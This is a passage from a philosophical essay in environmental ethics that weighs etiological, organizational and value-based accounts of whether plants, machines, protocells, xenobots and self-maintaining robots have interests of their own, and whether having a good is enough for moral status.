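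Her objection that an etiological account cannot handle new behaviours is less persuasive. She argues that on such an account a behaviour caused by a random mutation could never be good for a plant, however much it helped, because it had not been selected for. But neither Varner nor Basl requires that everything good for a plant have a history of selection. Factory-made fertilizer has no such history, yet it is good for a plant on both accounts because it helps the roots and leaves do what they were selected to do. A lucky mutation could be good for the plant in the same way. The exploding car is a more serious problem because its end is its own destruction, and Basl's theory gives no grounds for saying that a designer has given a thing an end that is bad for it.

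### Self-maintenance

The organizational account replaces the history of a thing with the way it now works. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, summarize it in a sentence: a trait's function is its contribution to maintaining the organization that in turn maintains the trait. In the version that the same philosophers published two years earlier, a part has a function if three conditions hold:

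1. The part contributes to maintaining the organization of the system it belongs to.
2. That organization in turn produces and maintains the part.
3. The system is *organizationally differentiated*, meaning that it produces distinct structures that each make their own contribution to keeping the whole in being.

Together, the first two conditions describe a loop that the account calls *closure*.

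A heart meets all three conditions. It pumps blood, which carries food and oxygen to the body's cells, including the heart's own, and the body repairs the heart along with its other parts. The lungs and kidneys do different jobs in the same loop. The heart's thumping contributes nothing to this loop, so it is not a function. A corkscrew doesn't meet the conditions, since pulling corks does nothing to produce or repair the corkscrew. People may look after corkscrews because they pull corks, but that loop runs through a household, and if anything maintains itself there, it is the household rather than the corkscrew.

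Saborido and colleagues also use a different standard for malfunction. They take the conditions a system needs in order to exist as norms for its own activity, so a part is supposed to do whatever the system needs from it to keep going. A leaking heart valve falls short of this standard. A part that has stopped contributing altogether is a harder case, because they define function by what a part currently does, and such a part seems to have no function left to fail at. The etiological account does better here because function on that account is based on what the part's predecessors did.

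Holm uses the organizational account to redefine interests. He proposes that a non-sentient organism has a biological interest in something if and only if that thing contributes to the organism's self-maintenance. He abandons Varner's definition because of an imaginary organism called Arto. Arto is a *protocell*, a simple living cell assembled from non-living chemicals, of the kind some researchers hope to build. It has a membrane, a metabolism and a genome, it can survive and reproduce in a dish, and nobody has programmed it to do any job. Its membrane lets in useful molecules and keeps out others, and Arto uses some of what comes in to repair the membrane. If damage stops the membrane from filtering, Arto will die.

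Varner would have to say that nothing has gone biologically wrong, because Arto has no ancestors and natural selection has never favoured its membrane for anything. A yeast cell with the same damage would have been harmed. Holm adds that Arto's descendants might acquire interests once they varied in ways that affected their survival and selection began to act on them. Damage could then be bad for one cell but not for another with an identical membrane, depending on what had happened to their relatives. It is hard to see why the history of a cell's relatives should make a difference to whether damage is bad for that cell.

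### Holm's four advantages and Basl's reply

Holm claims four advantages for his account, the first of which is that it covers artificial organisms as well as evolved ones. He also says that it is easier to apply. A biologist has to reconstruct the lives of plants that died long ago to find out what selection favoured a root for doing, but she can find out what keeps a plant going by studying the plant in front of her. This is convenient with organisms, but less so with machines, because their designers often leave drawings.

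Another advantage of his account, Holm argues, is that it removes conflicts between what a part is supposed to do and what is good for the whole. His example is the oncomouse, a laboratory mouse with a gene that causes cancer. If the gene has been selected for causing cancer, then on an etiological account it is supposed to do so, although cancer is bad for the mouse. On Holm's account, the gene is not supposed to cause cancer, because doing so does not help keep the mouse alive. Holm directs the example at Varner, but it is a clearer objection to Basl. Varner can deny that causing cancer is a biological function, because cancer was not adaptive for the mouse's wild ancestors. But Basl lets a designer's choices create ends, and researchers chose the gene because it causes cancer.

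The remaining advantage Holm sees in his account, and the one that matters most for machines, is that it supports the claim that organisms have interests in a sense in which artifacts do not. Unlike a telephone, a yeast cell keeps itself in existence. Holm concedes that engineers might one day build complex robots that maintain themselves, but replies that the claim is empirical. It holds for the past and present artifacts on which our intuitions are based, but need not hold for future ones.

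W. Grey Walter's recharging tortoises are a difficulty for that reply because they date from the 1940s. Holm describes a self-maintaining system as one that acts on its surroundings to maintain "at least some of" the conditions required for its own existence. A tortoise that drove to its hutch when its battery ran low came fairly close to that. Holm could answer that a flat battery ends a tortoise's activity but not its existence. Coyne (2019), in *The Ethics and Ontology of Synthetic Biology*, follows the philosopher Hans Jonas in making this point about machines in general. A machine is still complete when it is off, whereas an organism that stops metabolizing is dead. An organism also turns food into its own body, while the petrol a car burns never becomes part of the car. This answer separates the tortoise from a living thing, but it relies on self-production rather than the looser idea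 of maintaining some of the conditions for one's existence.

In a short 2012 reply to Holm, Basl agrees that Varner's version of the etiological theory fails, but thinks Holm is wrong to reject the whole theory. He argues that Arto has a history of selection because somebody designed it, and that this design gives its membrane the function of filtering. If designers' choices count as selection, the damage can be bad for Arto on an etiological account, as Holm wants.

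This answers the case as Holm describes it, but it makes Arto's interests depend on what happened in the laboratory. Protocell researchers rely on molecules that assemble themselves into larger structures. If a researcher chose a mixture because it would form a filtering membrane, the membrane has a function, but it has none if she was after something else and the membrane formed by luck. Two cells could therefore be exactly alike and differ in whether their membranes have a function, whereas Holm's definition gives the same result for both.

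Basl also denies that Holm has preserved the line between organisms and artifacts. If keeping itself going is what gives an organism interests, he argues, it would be arbitrary to ignore the same capacity in something that is not alive. Holm in effect accepts this, since he allows that some robots could have interests. But Basl already attributes interests to corkscrews and wheelbarrows, while Holm's account would extend them only to machines that could keep themselves going, which corkscrews can't do.

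### An organism with no ancestors and no designer

Broadening selection to include designers still does not cover an organism that has neither a designer nor ancestors. Kaufman imagined one that arose by spontaneous generation to argue against philosophers who make natural selection a condition of having interests. He pointed out that we could recognize what was good or bad for such an organism without knowing anything about its origin.

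The case is awkward for Attfield, who explains flourishing in terms of *inherited* capacities. He agrees with Kaufman that if two organisms had exactly the same structure and behaviour, it would be indefensible to deny interests to one because it lacked the other's evolutionary past. He answers that "inherited" means only that the organism has received a certain nature, from ancestors or otherwise. What matters is that this nature includes capacities for growth, self-maintenance, reproduction and health.

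This answer is sensible, but it brings Attfield close to the organizational account and makes it harder for him to exclude machines because of their origin. If the spontaneous organism's origin doesn't matter, he would need a reason other than having a maker to exclude a machine that could grow, maintain itself and reproduce.

Basl accepts the opposite conclusion, that an organism which popped into existence by pure chance would have no teleo interests. He says this is less shocking than it sounds, because a dog that appeared in this way would still feel pain and have psychological interests, so it would still be wrong to torture it. He is right about the dog, but his reply doesn't apply to an oak that appeared by chance, because oaks have no psychological interests.

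He also offers two comparisons. One is Neander's case of winged lions that suddenly come into existence. She argues that we could not determine what their wings were for without knowing their history. In the other, Basl's own, he throws some parts over his shoulder while searching a box of gears for a lost tool, and by chance they land in the arrangement of a clock. He says that this "instant clock" is not for telling the time, and that nothing is frustrated when nobody winds it.

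The clock case is convincing for clocks, because nothing in a set of gears makes telling the time matter more than ticking, so the purpose has to come from somewhere else. An instant oak, by contrast, would draw up water, seal its wounds and replace its leaves, and it would die if it stopped doing these things. Similarly, we might not be able to say whether a lion's wings were for flight or for display and still know that the lion needed water. Neander's example shows that history may be needed to fix the function of a part, but not that it is needed to fix what is good for the whole animal. Someone could therefore accept an etiological account of functions and still reject an etiological account of interests. McShane rejects the etiological account of interests and takes no side on functions.

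### Flames and hurricanes

The organizational account also has unwelcome implications. A candle flame keeps itself burning. Its heat melts and vaporizes the wax that feeds it, and the rising hot air carries off waste gases and draws in fresh oxygen. A hurricane maintains itself too. Warm seawater evaporates, and the vapour condenses as it rises, releasing heat that makes the air rise faster and draw in more moist air below. If whatever contributes to a thing's self-maintenance is good for it, then wax is good for flames and warm seas are good for hurricanes.

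Holm acknowledged this in 2012 as the main problem for his proposal. In *Teleology and biocentrism* (2017), he returned to the organizational account as a possible response to the wider question of which things a theory of ends should cover. Moosavi cites him and Hoffmann (2022) for the point that arguments from function risk attributing a good to flames and hurricanes as well as to artifacts. Basl regards this result as a reason to prefer his own view. He says a candle flame might count as an artifact, but a natural hurricane is a paradigm case of something with no function and no ends.

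A definition of interests could exclude flames by requiring differentiation, as Mossio and colleagues do for functions. A living cell builds a membrane, enzymes and other structures that depend on one another, but Holm thinks a flame produces no such structures. His definition of interests omits this requirement, so flames have interests on his account even though no part of a flame has a function on Mossio and colleagues' account. He could add the requirement, but he prefers to accept that flames and hurricanes have interests and to leave open whether those interests matter morally.

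Requiring a system to have differentiated parts might not exclude hurricanes or flames. A hurricane has an eye, a wall of cloud around it and spiral bands of rain, which arguably contribute to the circulation in different ways. A flame has a dark inner zone where wax vapour collects and a bright zone where soot glows. Whether such a system counts as differentiated seems to depend partly on how finely we describe it, and a biocentrist would not want a hurricane's interests to depend on that.

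Coyne excludes fire for a different reason. He says that matter constantly passes through a flame, but that this turnover does not serve a persisting form, as it does in an organism. But a flame in still air keeps its shape for hours while its matter changes completely, and it isn't obvious what "serve" adds unless one already thinks that the organism has a good and the flame doesn't.

Moosavi reports a stranger case from Justin Garson. In panic disorder, a person mistakes an ordinary bodily sensation for a sign of catastrophe and has an attack. Fear of another attack makes him watch his body more closely, so he notices more sensations to misread. He also avoids the places where attacks happened and never learns that they were safe. Each of these habits helps sustain the disorder in a different way, and the disorder sustains the habits. According to Garson, it meets the conditions of closure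 and differentiation. Yet doctors treat the pattern as a dysfunction, and nobody thinks therapy is bad for the panic disorder in a way anyone should regret.

Moosavi argues that a causal loop cannot by itself make anything a benefit. Unless a system's survival is already good, the fact that a part helps it survive does not show that the part does any good. She makes the same objection to appeals to natural selection, citing Bedau's argument that simple replicating crystals in clay can meet the conditions for natural selection without having any ends. A defender of the etiological account can insist that the crystals do have ends in a technical sense, but would then have to explain why achieving them benefits a crystal.

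### Verdicts on six cases

The table below is about ends. A thing with ends has a good of its own only if achieving them benefits it. Basl accepts that achieving them does, while Moosavi disputes this. The column on selection follows Basl, who counts designers' choices as selection. On Varner's narrower version, only the oak among the six examples would have ends.

The recharging robot is Walter's tortoise, and the self-copying machine is a built version of von Neumann's early design. The second is the hardest to place on the organizational account. Its copying does nothing for the original, but Saborido and colleagues extend the account to reproduction by treating parent and offspring as stages of one organization that spans generations. On that view, a line of copying machines might qualify even though no single machine does. McShane offers a reason to doubt that this would give any one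 machine a good, which is that a plant that spends its last reserves on seed in a drought seems to sacrifice its own welfare to its offspring.

| Thing | Feedback: does it return to a state after disturbance? | Selection: did nature or a designer select for an effect? | Self-maintenance: does it keep itself in being? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can opener | No. It corrects for nothing. | Yes. Its maker chose the parts because they open cans. | No. Opening cans does not produce or repair the opener. |
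| Thermostat | Yes. It returns the room to the set temperature. | Yes. Its maker chose the strip and switch to control heating. | No. It regulates the room and not itself. |
| Recharging robot | Yes. It restores its battery charge. | Yes. Walter chose a circuit that made it seek light and recharge. | Not fully. It finds power but produces and repairs none of its parts. |
| Self-copying machine | No. It carries out the instructions on its tape without correcting for disturbances. | Yes. Its designer chose the parts because together they make a copy. | Not as an individual. A line of such machines might qualify. |
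| Candle flame | Doubtful. It recovers from a draught, but perhaps only as a marble settles in a bowl. | Not in itself. Someone who lights a candle to read by may give the flame an end. | Yes for Holm, since it sustains its own burning. Mossio and colleagues would find no functions in its parts. |
| Oak | Yes. It adjusts its pores to limit water loss and bends back toward the light. | Yes. Natural selection favoured its ancestors' roots and leaves for what they did. | Yes. Its parts feed and rebuild one another. |

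## The argument from plants to machines

An oak has ends whether we define them by feedback, selection or self-maintenance, while a can opener has them only if a designer's choices count as a kind of selection. Most defenders of moral status for plants deny that these choices count, but critics have argued since the 1970s that they have no good reason to deny it.

### The parity argument

The critics' case is easiest to judge when its steps are laid out separately:

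1. Plants have interests, although they have no minds.
2. They have interests because they are organized toward ends.
3. Machines are organized toward ends too.
4. No difference between plants and machines matters to whether being organized toward ends gives a thing interests.
5. Machines therefore have interests too.

"Interests" here means what is good for a thing, whether or not it cares. The belief that plants have interests rests on examples like acid in the soil, which seems bad for a maple no matter what anyone wants from the tree. The idea that plants are organized toward ends is meant to explain these examples. Hardly anyone denies that machines are organized toward ends too. Even Attfield, who thinks machines have no interests, accepts that they have built-in purposes.

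That leaves the claim that no difference matters, and nobody can prove a claim of that kind outright. Its defenders can only argue that each suggested difference is irrelevant, and a new suggestion can always reopen the question.

People have used the argument for opposite purposes. Feinberg and Steve Sapontzis thought it absurd that a car could have interests, so they concluded that being organized toward ends can't give a tree interests either. Moosavi reports that Antoine Dussault named this objection the *reductio ad artificium*, and Holm treats it as a problem about the scope of biocentrism. Basl accepts that machines have interests, though he finds the conclusion odd.

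The two best-known versions of the argument are conditional. Kaufman argued in 1994 that if trees have interests and qualify for moral consideration, then so do machines. He didn't believe that trees have interests, since he thought only beings capable of preferences have them. Basl's version, from *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, is the Comparable Welfare Thesis: "If non-sentient organisms have teleo interests, mere machines have teleo interests." Someone who thinks that neither plants nor machines have interests can accept this thesis. It also doesn't claim the converse, that if machines have teleo interests, plants do too.

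Kaufman's conditional covers moral consideration as well as interests, while Basl's covers only interests. A reader who thinks maples have a good of their own and accepts Basl's thesis must grant that a mower has one too, but need not think it wrong to scrap the mower.

### Kaufman on mechanisms

Kaufman was replying to philosophers, including Attfield, who held that machines lack interests because their ends are not their own. As Attfield reports the reply, Kaufman regards talk of ends as a convenient way of describing behaviour that could in principle be explained mechanically. People readily drop such talk for machines, because the builders understand the workings, but keep it for plants, because nobody understands plants so well. For example, it was natural to say that a seedling was trying to reach the light until botanists worked out that the shoot grows faster on its shaded side. For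 Kaufman, this is a difference in what people know, not in the things themselves. Plants are mechanisms too, and their goal-directed behaviour comes from ordinary causes among their parts. Kaufman concludes that it can't matter much whether a thing's ends are its own or derivative.

Attfield answers that this argument would prove too much. Kaufman mentions that on some views people are also mechanisms. If they are, and if understanding a mechanism means giving up talk of its ends, a complete neuroscience would leave people without ends, and anyone who makes interests depend on ends would have to say that people have no interests. Kaufman can avoid this result because he makes interests depend on preferences, and a woman's preference for tea doesn't disappear when its causes are explained.

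Attfield's better point is that Kaufman has confused two senses of "ends". People who say that a mower is for cutting grass mean that its designers built it to do so, not that it wants to, and a mechanic who understands every part of the mower has no reason to stop saying it. Purposes of this sort come from somebody's intentions, whereas the growth of a wild maple does not. Attfield is surely right about the mechanic, so Kaufman's attempt to put plants and machines on a par by explaining both mechanically fails. This still leaves open whether it matters where a purpose comes from.

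Unlike most other defenders of plants, Attfield denies that plants have ends of their own. He says that having such ends means having conscious purposes, which no sensible person ascribes to a maple. A maple can flourish by developing its inherited capacities, and can be in good or bad health, without pursuing anything. If he is right, the parity argument can't be extended from plants to machines, because ends were what the two had in common. Attfield even says that built-in purposes make machines less like most living things.

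Plants also have capacities whose exercise does them no good, which is a difficulty for this reply. An oak can burn, and old oaks characteristically go hollow, but Attfield would not say that an oak flourishes by doing either. The capacities he names are growth, self-maintenance and reproduction, and the obvious reason for choosing these is that they keep the oak alive and perpetuate its kind. That is roughly what other biocentrists mean when they call an oak organized toward ends. Attfield therefore still seems to need the idea of ends, even though he has dropped the word and its suggestion of conscious purpose.

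### Whose ends are they?

Other biocentrists accepted that machines have ends but argued that those ends belong to somebody else. According to McShane, they wanted to say that a tree has interests and that nothing lifeless does. Rocks were easy to exclude, since no part of a rock is for anything, but cars were harder, because an oil pump has the function of moving oil around the engine and the lubrication system as a whole has a goal. So they granted that a car may have a good but denied that this good is the car's own. On this view, what is good for a car depends only on how people want to use it or what condition they want it to be in.

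Taylor states the derivativeness objection in *Respect for Nature*, where he calls the goals of a living thing "original" and those of a machine "derivative". Goodpaster thought that plants' "obvious tendencies to maintain and heal themselves" made it hard to deny that they have interests, but he too thought that the ends of artifacts come from people. Both quotations come from Moosavi, who considers Taylor's statement of the objection the most explicit.

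Varner agreed that machines have no interests, but McShane notes that he criticized one argument for this view, which claims that nobody can explain an artifact's goals without mentioning its designers' goals. He relied instead on the fact that natural selection produced oaks but not can openers. Moosavi objects that Varner never explains why this difference should affect whether a thing has a good. A biologist might care whether natural selection or breeders shaped an animal's legs, but a broken leg is bad for the animal in either case.

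Basl, partly in work with Sandler, distinguishes two of the several things Taylor's word "derivative" could mean. A thing is *use-derivative* if it exists only because somebody has a use for it. It is *explanatorily derivative* if explaining why it has its ends requires mentioning someone else's intentions or ends. A lawnmower is derivative in both ways. It exists only because people want short grass, and explaining why its blade spins at a particular height requires mentioning what its designers wanted.

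Basl argues in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* that a thing can have interests of its own even if it exists for others' use or people brought it into existence, because both are true of plants that plainly have interests. Farmers grow corn only because people and animals eat it, but a drought would be bad for a field of corn even if the farmer had abandoned it. If foresters cleared a wood and replanted it with the same species, the new trees would have the same interests as the old ones.

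In his replies about explanation, Basl first imagines a parent who has influenced a daughter's choice of career so much that nobody could explain her ambitions without mentioning the parent's intentions. A promotion would still benefit the daughter, not the parent's plan. Basl adds that dogs are as they are because of early humans' intentions, and that many plants probably evolved in response to the intentions of other primates. If being shaped by others' intentions deprived a thing of a good of its own, many organisms would have none, and biocentrism would fail along with the claim that machines have interests.

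### Are these cases like a machine?

Basl's examples refute the claim that nothing created for use can have a good of its own. They don't show that being created for use can *give* a thing a good, which is what he needs for machines. Everything on his list has some other claim to a good. Corn draws up water and replaces damaged leaves, as the wild grasses it comes from did before there were farmers. A dog feels pain, and the daughter wants the promotion. Events could help or harm each of these even if we left out the purposes people had for them, whereas a corkscrew without people's purposes is just a piece of bent steel.

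If the daughter's parents steered her into accountancy and she has hated every day of it, a promotion that brings more accounts and no more money may do her no good, even though it fits their plan. So when a promotion does benefit her, it must be because of her own attitudes or needs, not the plan. A mere machine has no attitudes, and whether it has needs is the point in dispute.

Basl could fairly answer that maples don't have attitudes either. A closer comparison would be an end that a plant has only because people gave it one. Rose breeders have produced double flowers, in which extra petals replace some of the stamens that make pollen. They chose these roses for their full blooms, so if breeders' choices create ends, bearing extra petals is one of the rose's ends. The extra petals benefit the gardener and perhaps the florist, but it is very hard to believe that they benefit the rose,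 even though they have as good a selection history as the corkscrew's spiral.

Someone who already accepts Basl's theory of ends can reply that the petals benefit the rose a little but harm it more through lost pollen. The example doesn't rule this out, but the only reason to believe in the small benefit is the theory itself. The examples of corn, dogs and children were supposed to give independent support for extending that theory to machines.

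Basl's replies therefore do not defeat the derivativeness objection, but its defenders still need to explain in what sense the corkscrew's end is derivative and the corn's is not, given that people are responsible for both.

### Moosavi's answer: who benefits?

Moosavi's account of that sense starts from a theory of functions that Mark Bedau and Peter McLaughlin defend. On this theory, calling something a function assumes that its performance is good for someone or something. We would not say that the heart is for pumping blood unless we thought of the results of pumping, such as survival, as good. According to Moosavi, even Larry Wright, who started the etiological approach, has come to accept a value-based view.

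From there she argues by elimination. If a part has a function, something benefits when the part performs it. At least some functions of an organism's parts do not depend on the interests of anything outside it. A tree's roots have the function of taking up water whether or not anybody wants the tree. The beneficiary can't be outside the tree, so it must be the tree, and a thing that benefits has a good of its own.

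The same reasoning gives a different result for a car. A car regularly carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but only carrying people is its function, because that is the effect people find useful. Moosavi does not mean that any use will do, since a driver who uses his car to frighten cyclists does not make that one of its functions. But whether designers or the public decide what a car is for, the answer depends on human ends. A car's functions therefore benefit people, and they give us no reason to think that the car benefits too.

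On this account, an end is derivative if it would not count as an end without its connection to something else's ends. Having a maker does not by itself make a thing's ends derivative. Basl and Sandler's examples concern what caused a thing to exist or to be the way it is, whereas Moosavi asks whether the thing would still have ends without its connection to people. If a car popped into existence in a world without people, it could still roll downhill or burn petrol, but it would not have failed at anything when it stopped. A lion in that world would be as goal-directed as any other lion.

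She illustrates the difference with a Merino sheep. People bred it for long wool, so producing wool for textiles is a derivative end. But the sheep also maintains itself, grows and reproduces, and its legs and heart have functions unrelated to textiles. This explains why a sheep bred for our use can still have a good. It also fits the double rose, whose roots, unlike its petals, are not for us.

Moosavi takes from Daniel Nicholson an observation that supports her view. We can ask what a car is for, as well as what its pump is for. We can also ask what an oak's root is for, but it is odd to ask what the oak is for, unless somebody planted it as a windbreak. We should expect this if having a function implies that something else benefits, because the root serves the oak and the car serves us, while a wild oak serves nothing in particular.

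This is the best available statement of the derivativeness objection, but its argument by elimination overlooks possible beneficiaries besides the organism and things unconnected with it. A honeybee's sting protects her colony, but she usually dies after stinging a mammal because the barbed sting tears out of her body. Similarly, an oak's acorns arguably serve its lineage. Moosavi needs only *some* functions to benefit the organism itself, and roots are a much more convincing example than acorns. Still, the absence of a human beneficiary doesn't by itself show who the beneficiary is.

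A reader might also think the argument is circular, since it derives plants' interests from a notion of function that already includes interests. Moosavi replies that philosophers of biology have reasons for using this notion that have nothing to do with the dispute about plants, and that it implies only that something benefits, not what. That is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, but it won't persuade a sceptic. Feinberg would deny that a plant's functions are independent of ours, and a philosopher who thinks "function" in biology is shorthand for a selection history would reject the starting point. Moosavi concedes that her argument depends on the value-based theory and can't independently establish which things have interests. It shows that people who already think of roots as serving the tree are committed to the tree's having a good.

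Moosavi's account is weakest for a hypothetical robot that maintains itself. Such a robot, on an uninhabited planet, might mine metal, cast new bearings and replace its worn ones. The bearings seem to do for the robot what roots do for an oak. Moosavi could say that the robot's ends are derivative because engineers gave them to it, but that appeals to causal history, which she says is irrelevant. She would be more consistent if she accepted that the robot benefits from its own repairs. Her argument would then exclude mowers, knives and cars from having a good of their own, but not machines in general.

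### Organisms that somebody designed

People have altered organisms by breeding for thousands of years and by genetic engineering for decades. Synthetic biologists aim to go further and create organisms designed entirely by humans, which would be both artifacts and living things. McShane explains that this difference matters to the debate because a defender of Varner can say that natural selection is still responsible for many of a modified organism's parts, but can't say that of an organism designed from scratch.

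Basl and Sandler develop the point by imagining two plants identical in structure and behaviour, one evolved and one synthetic. Someone steps on both and crushes the vessels that carry their water. Both plants wilt for the same reason, and the same treatment would save them. Yet, as with Holm's protocell, Varner's theory implies that only the evolved plant has been harmed, which many theorists find hard to accept.

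Basl thinks cases like this cast doubt on what he calls "a central dogma of environmental ethics", the belief that organisms have goods of their own that are due moral consideration and artifacts do not. Sandler (2012), in *Is artefactualness a value-relevant property of living things?*, asks whether being an artifact detracts from the value of something alive. The question arises because people often regard artifacts as valuable only as instruments and living things as valuable in themselves, sometimes precisely because they are natural, and a living artifact fits both descriptions.

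Dunnington gives a religious version of the same difficulty. If only undesigned selection could give a thing ends, then plants that God had designed for certain purposes would have no ends. That would be strange, because people usually think that design by an intelligent being makes purposes more evident.

These cases count heavily against treating natural origin as the relevant difference, but they give much weaker support to the claim that a lawnmower has interests. The synthetic plant is like the evolved plant in everything except origin. If we group the two together because they grow, wilt and recover in the same way, we have a reason to leave out the mower, which does none of these things and has little in common with the synthetic plant except being artificial.

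Basl connects the synthetic plant to the mower through his theory that a designer's choices are a form of selection. But there are other ways to explain why crushed vessels are bad for a synthetic plant. Holm's explanation is that the plant maintains itself, and Moosavi's is that it has functions that serve nobody else. Attfield can explain it too, since he allows that a genetically engineered organism can flourish, though not in quite the same way as its unmodified relatives. Each of these explanations applies to the synthetic plant but not to the mower.

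### Xenobots

*Consider the Xenobot*, by Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj, discusses xenobots, real objects that are hard to classify as organisms or machines. An evolutionary algorithm generates designs for tiny bodies and improves them according to how well they perform a task. Researchers then build the best designs from stem cells taken from African clawed frog embryos. Xenobots are probably not sentient, but they can move through water and heal after damage, and a later version could replicate itself.

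Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj chose the xenobot as a "most likely" case, one that even strict environmental ethicists should admit to moral consideration. They say such ethicists would require a candidate to be an individual, to be alive and pursue biological goals such as self-preservation, and to have come into existence without human intervention. The xenobot arguably meets every condition except the last, which it clearly fails. It is therefore a good case against people who require life and biological goals, but not against anyone who sincerely requires naturalness.

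They think people could reasonably dispute that a xenobot is alive, so they ultimately base its claim to moral consideration on "being in existence", a criterion that W. Murray Hunt proposed in 1980 and that covers inanimate objects. They then use Benjamin Hale's distinction between which things to consider and what to consider about them. Once the xenobot qualifies because it exists, all its traits are relevant, including its abilities to move, repair itself and replicate. They conclude that preventing a xenobot from exercising these abilities is wrong unless there is a justification, but they leave open how much weight its claims would have against those of people or animals.

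The criterion of existence is very easy to meet, since even gravel and can openers exist. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the capacities, and here Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj rely on a principle from environmental ethics, that people should not interfere with the flourishing of non-human beings without good reason. That principle applies only to things that can flourish, so a sceptic would want them to show that a xenobot's healing is good *for the xenobot*, in the way that a maple's healing seems good for the maple.

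Even if the xenobot is a machine, we can learn very little from it about ordinary machines, because it is made of frog cells. Its capacity to heal presumably comes largely from the living tissue, while the algorithm gave it a shape suited to somebody's task. As with the Merino sheep, people added ends derived from their own purposes to something already alive, whereas a can opener has no living tissue.

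Hoły-Łuczaj has also defended a position that would include can openers directly. As the two writers summarize her earlier work, physical artifacts are morally considerable because people can affect them, and each has an interest in maintaining its existence and identity. Digital artifacts don't qualify, since they have no physical integrity to lose. This position doesn't require artifacts to have ends, but a boulder can also lose its physical integrity, so the charge of arbitrariness applies again.

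### Three ways out and what they cost

In his 2019 book, Basl turns the parity argument into a dilemma for biocentrists, which Dunnington sets out. Basl maintains that only selection could give a mindless organism a welfare. Biocentrists who reject this account cannot explain the welfare of plants and should give up biocentrism. Those who accept it must also grant a welfare to corkscrews and computers, and therefore moral status, since they hold that whatever has a welfare has moral status. Basl adds that selection sometimes acts on groups of organisms, but rarely on whole species and never on ecosystems. Biocentrists would therefore have to include some apparently arbitrary groups and leave out most species and all ecosystems, which environmentalists most want to protect.

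One response is to accept that machines have a welfare too. Basl does this, but he denies that having a welfare gives anything moral status. His position is consistent and applies one theory to evolved plants, synthetic plants and corkscrews. It also accepts the result that, according to McShane, earlier theorists were trying to avoid. Biocentrists can't use it to defend the moral status of trees, because whatever keeps a corkscrew's welfare from mattering morally presumably applies to a tree's welfare as well.

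The argument also makes it hard to count how many things have interests. Basl ties an organism's ends to selection at the level of whole individuals, but Moosavi objects that this account still implies that parts such as the heart have interests of their own, because selection shaped them too. Cars raise the same problem, because their designers chose the parts as well as the whole. When a mechanic throws out a worn pump and fits a new one, the repair seems good for the car but very bad for the old pump. Basl could restrict interests to complete machines, but he would then have to say whether an engine on a workbench counts as one.

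Another response is to deny interests to plants as well. Someone who takes this view can agree that roots are for drawing up water and that machines have purposes, but deny that either fact makes anything good for the oak or the machine in the sense that matters to welfare. Basl mentions arguments of this kind by Jeff Behrends and Connie Rosati, on which teleo interests are only *relative goods*. On this view, water is good for the oak only in that it serves one of the oak's ends, just as a longer fuse is good for delaying an explosion.

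Acid then harms a maple only in this thin sense, which many people will find hard to believe. Attfield also objects that a theory that ties interests to preferences distorts the good of human beings. He argues that people have an interest in their health and in developing their faculties whatever they prefer, and that someone whose capacities go undeveloped is stunted. But his opponent can hold that health and knowledge are good for people regardless of their preferences, and still good only for beings with some sort of mind. She can't remain a biocentrist, though, so if she wants to protect forests, it will have to be for the sake of the animals and people that depend on them, or for a value unrelated to the trees' welfare.

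The remaining way out is to defend the line between plants and machines, and its cost varies with the defence:

- Attfield has to explain why some inherited capacities contribute to a plant's good and others don't, without appealing to ends.
- Moosavi has to accept that value is part of the natural world and not something people read into it, which many philosophers of biology would reject.
- Holm avoids that commitment, but he has to answer the objection that flames and hurricanes maintain themselves too.
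- A religious biocentrist could say that only what God has selected for a purpose has a welfare. Dunnington suggests this reply, which is available only to people who believe in God and who have some reason to think that God's purposes extend to weeds and not to corkscrews.

Dunnington also mentions a way around the dilemma, which is to base the moral status of plants on something other than their welfare. The parity argument would then be irrelevant, but a biocentrist who took this route could no longer explain why poisoning a tree is wrong by saying that the poison is bad for the tree.

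A person's existing beliefs determine which response requires the smallest concession. Someone who is confident that acid harms maples can keep that belief and exclude mowers with a moderate concession, since a mower lacks nearly everything that makes it plausible that a maple has interests. For someone without that confidence, it is simpler to deny interests to both. However, none of the secular defences lets biocentrists exclude machines permanently. These defences rely on growth, repair and functions that serve nobody else, and an engineer might someday build a machine that had them all. To exclude that machine as well, a biocentrist would have to say that being alive matters in itself, and explain why without pointing to anything the machine also does.

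## Whether having a good is enough for moral status

Suppose an explorer finds the robot that casts its own bearings. It has seized up on its uninhabited planet, and she has a can of oil. Even if the arguments about ends favour the robot, so that the oil would be good for the robot itself and not only for its builders, she might have no moral reason to use it. The same question arises for a lawnmower if Basl is right that designers' choices can give a machine a good.

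### From benefit to moral concern

Goodpaster's argument from beneficence is the usual way of getting from a good to moral status. It has four steps:

1. Doing good and avoiding harm are central to ethics.
2. We can do good or harm only to things that have a good of their own.
3. Things with a good of their own are therefore the possible beneficiaries of moral action.
4. Possible beneficiaries ought to receive moral consideration.

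If we grant that the robot has a good, the first three steps are easy to accept. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which Attfield says in a note that he is assuming here because he has defended it elsewhere. It doesn't follow from the first three. Similarly, only people with bank accounts can receive a bank transfer, but that doesn't entitle every account holder to one.

The step from having a good to having moral status is attractive because we seem to take it all the time. If a fallen beam is crushing a stranger, that is reason enough to lift it, and anyone who agreed that it was bad for her but asked why it mattered would seem to have missed something. But the stranger is in pain, wants to get out, and has a body that can't work properly under the beam, so we can't tell from her case which of these facts makes her good matter. DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, thinks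 it would be "a kind of bigotry" to deny all moral consideration to beings with interests, but he is talking about beings with "experiential welfares", which a mower doesn't have.

In *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, Dussault (2018) follows Goodpaster in distinguishing *candidates* for moral considerability from things that have it. Something is a candidate if it makes sense to suppose that we owe it consideration, which requires that we can benefit or harm it. Goodpaster's argument shows at most that a machine with a good is a candidate.

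### Taylor and O'Neill on the missing step

Taylor does not think that having a good is enough for moral status. In *Respect for Nature*, he holds that someone can accept that an organism has a good of its own and still deny, without contradiction, that it has *inherent worth*. Having inherent worth means that moral agents owe the organism consideration and should treat its good as an end in itself.

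To connect the two, Taylor describes a "biocentric outlook on nature" made up of four beliefs: humans belong to the Earth's community of life on the same terms as other living things, the members of that community depend on one another, each organism is a teleological centre of life, and humans are not inherently superior to other living things. He argues that a rational and well-informed person would adopt this outlook, and that respect for living things is the attitude that fits it.

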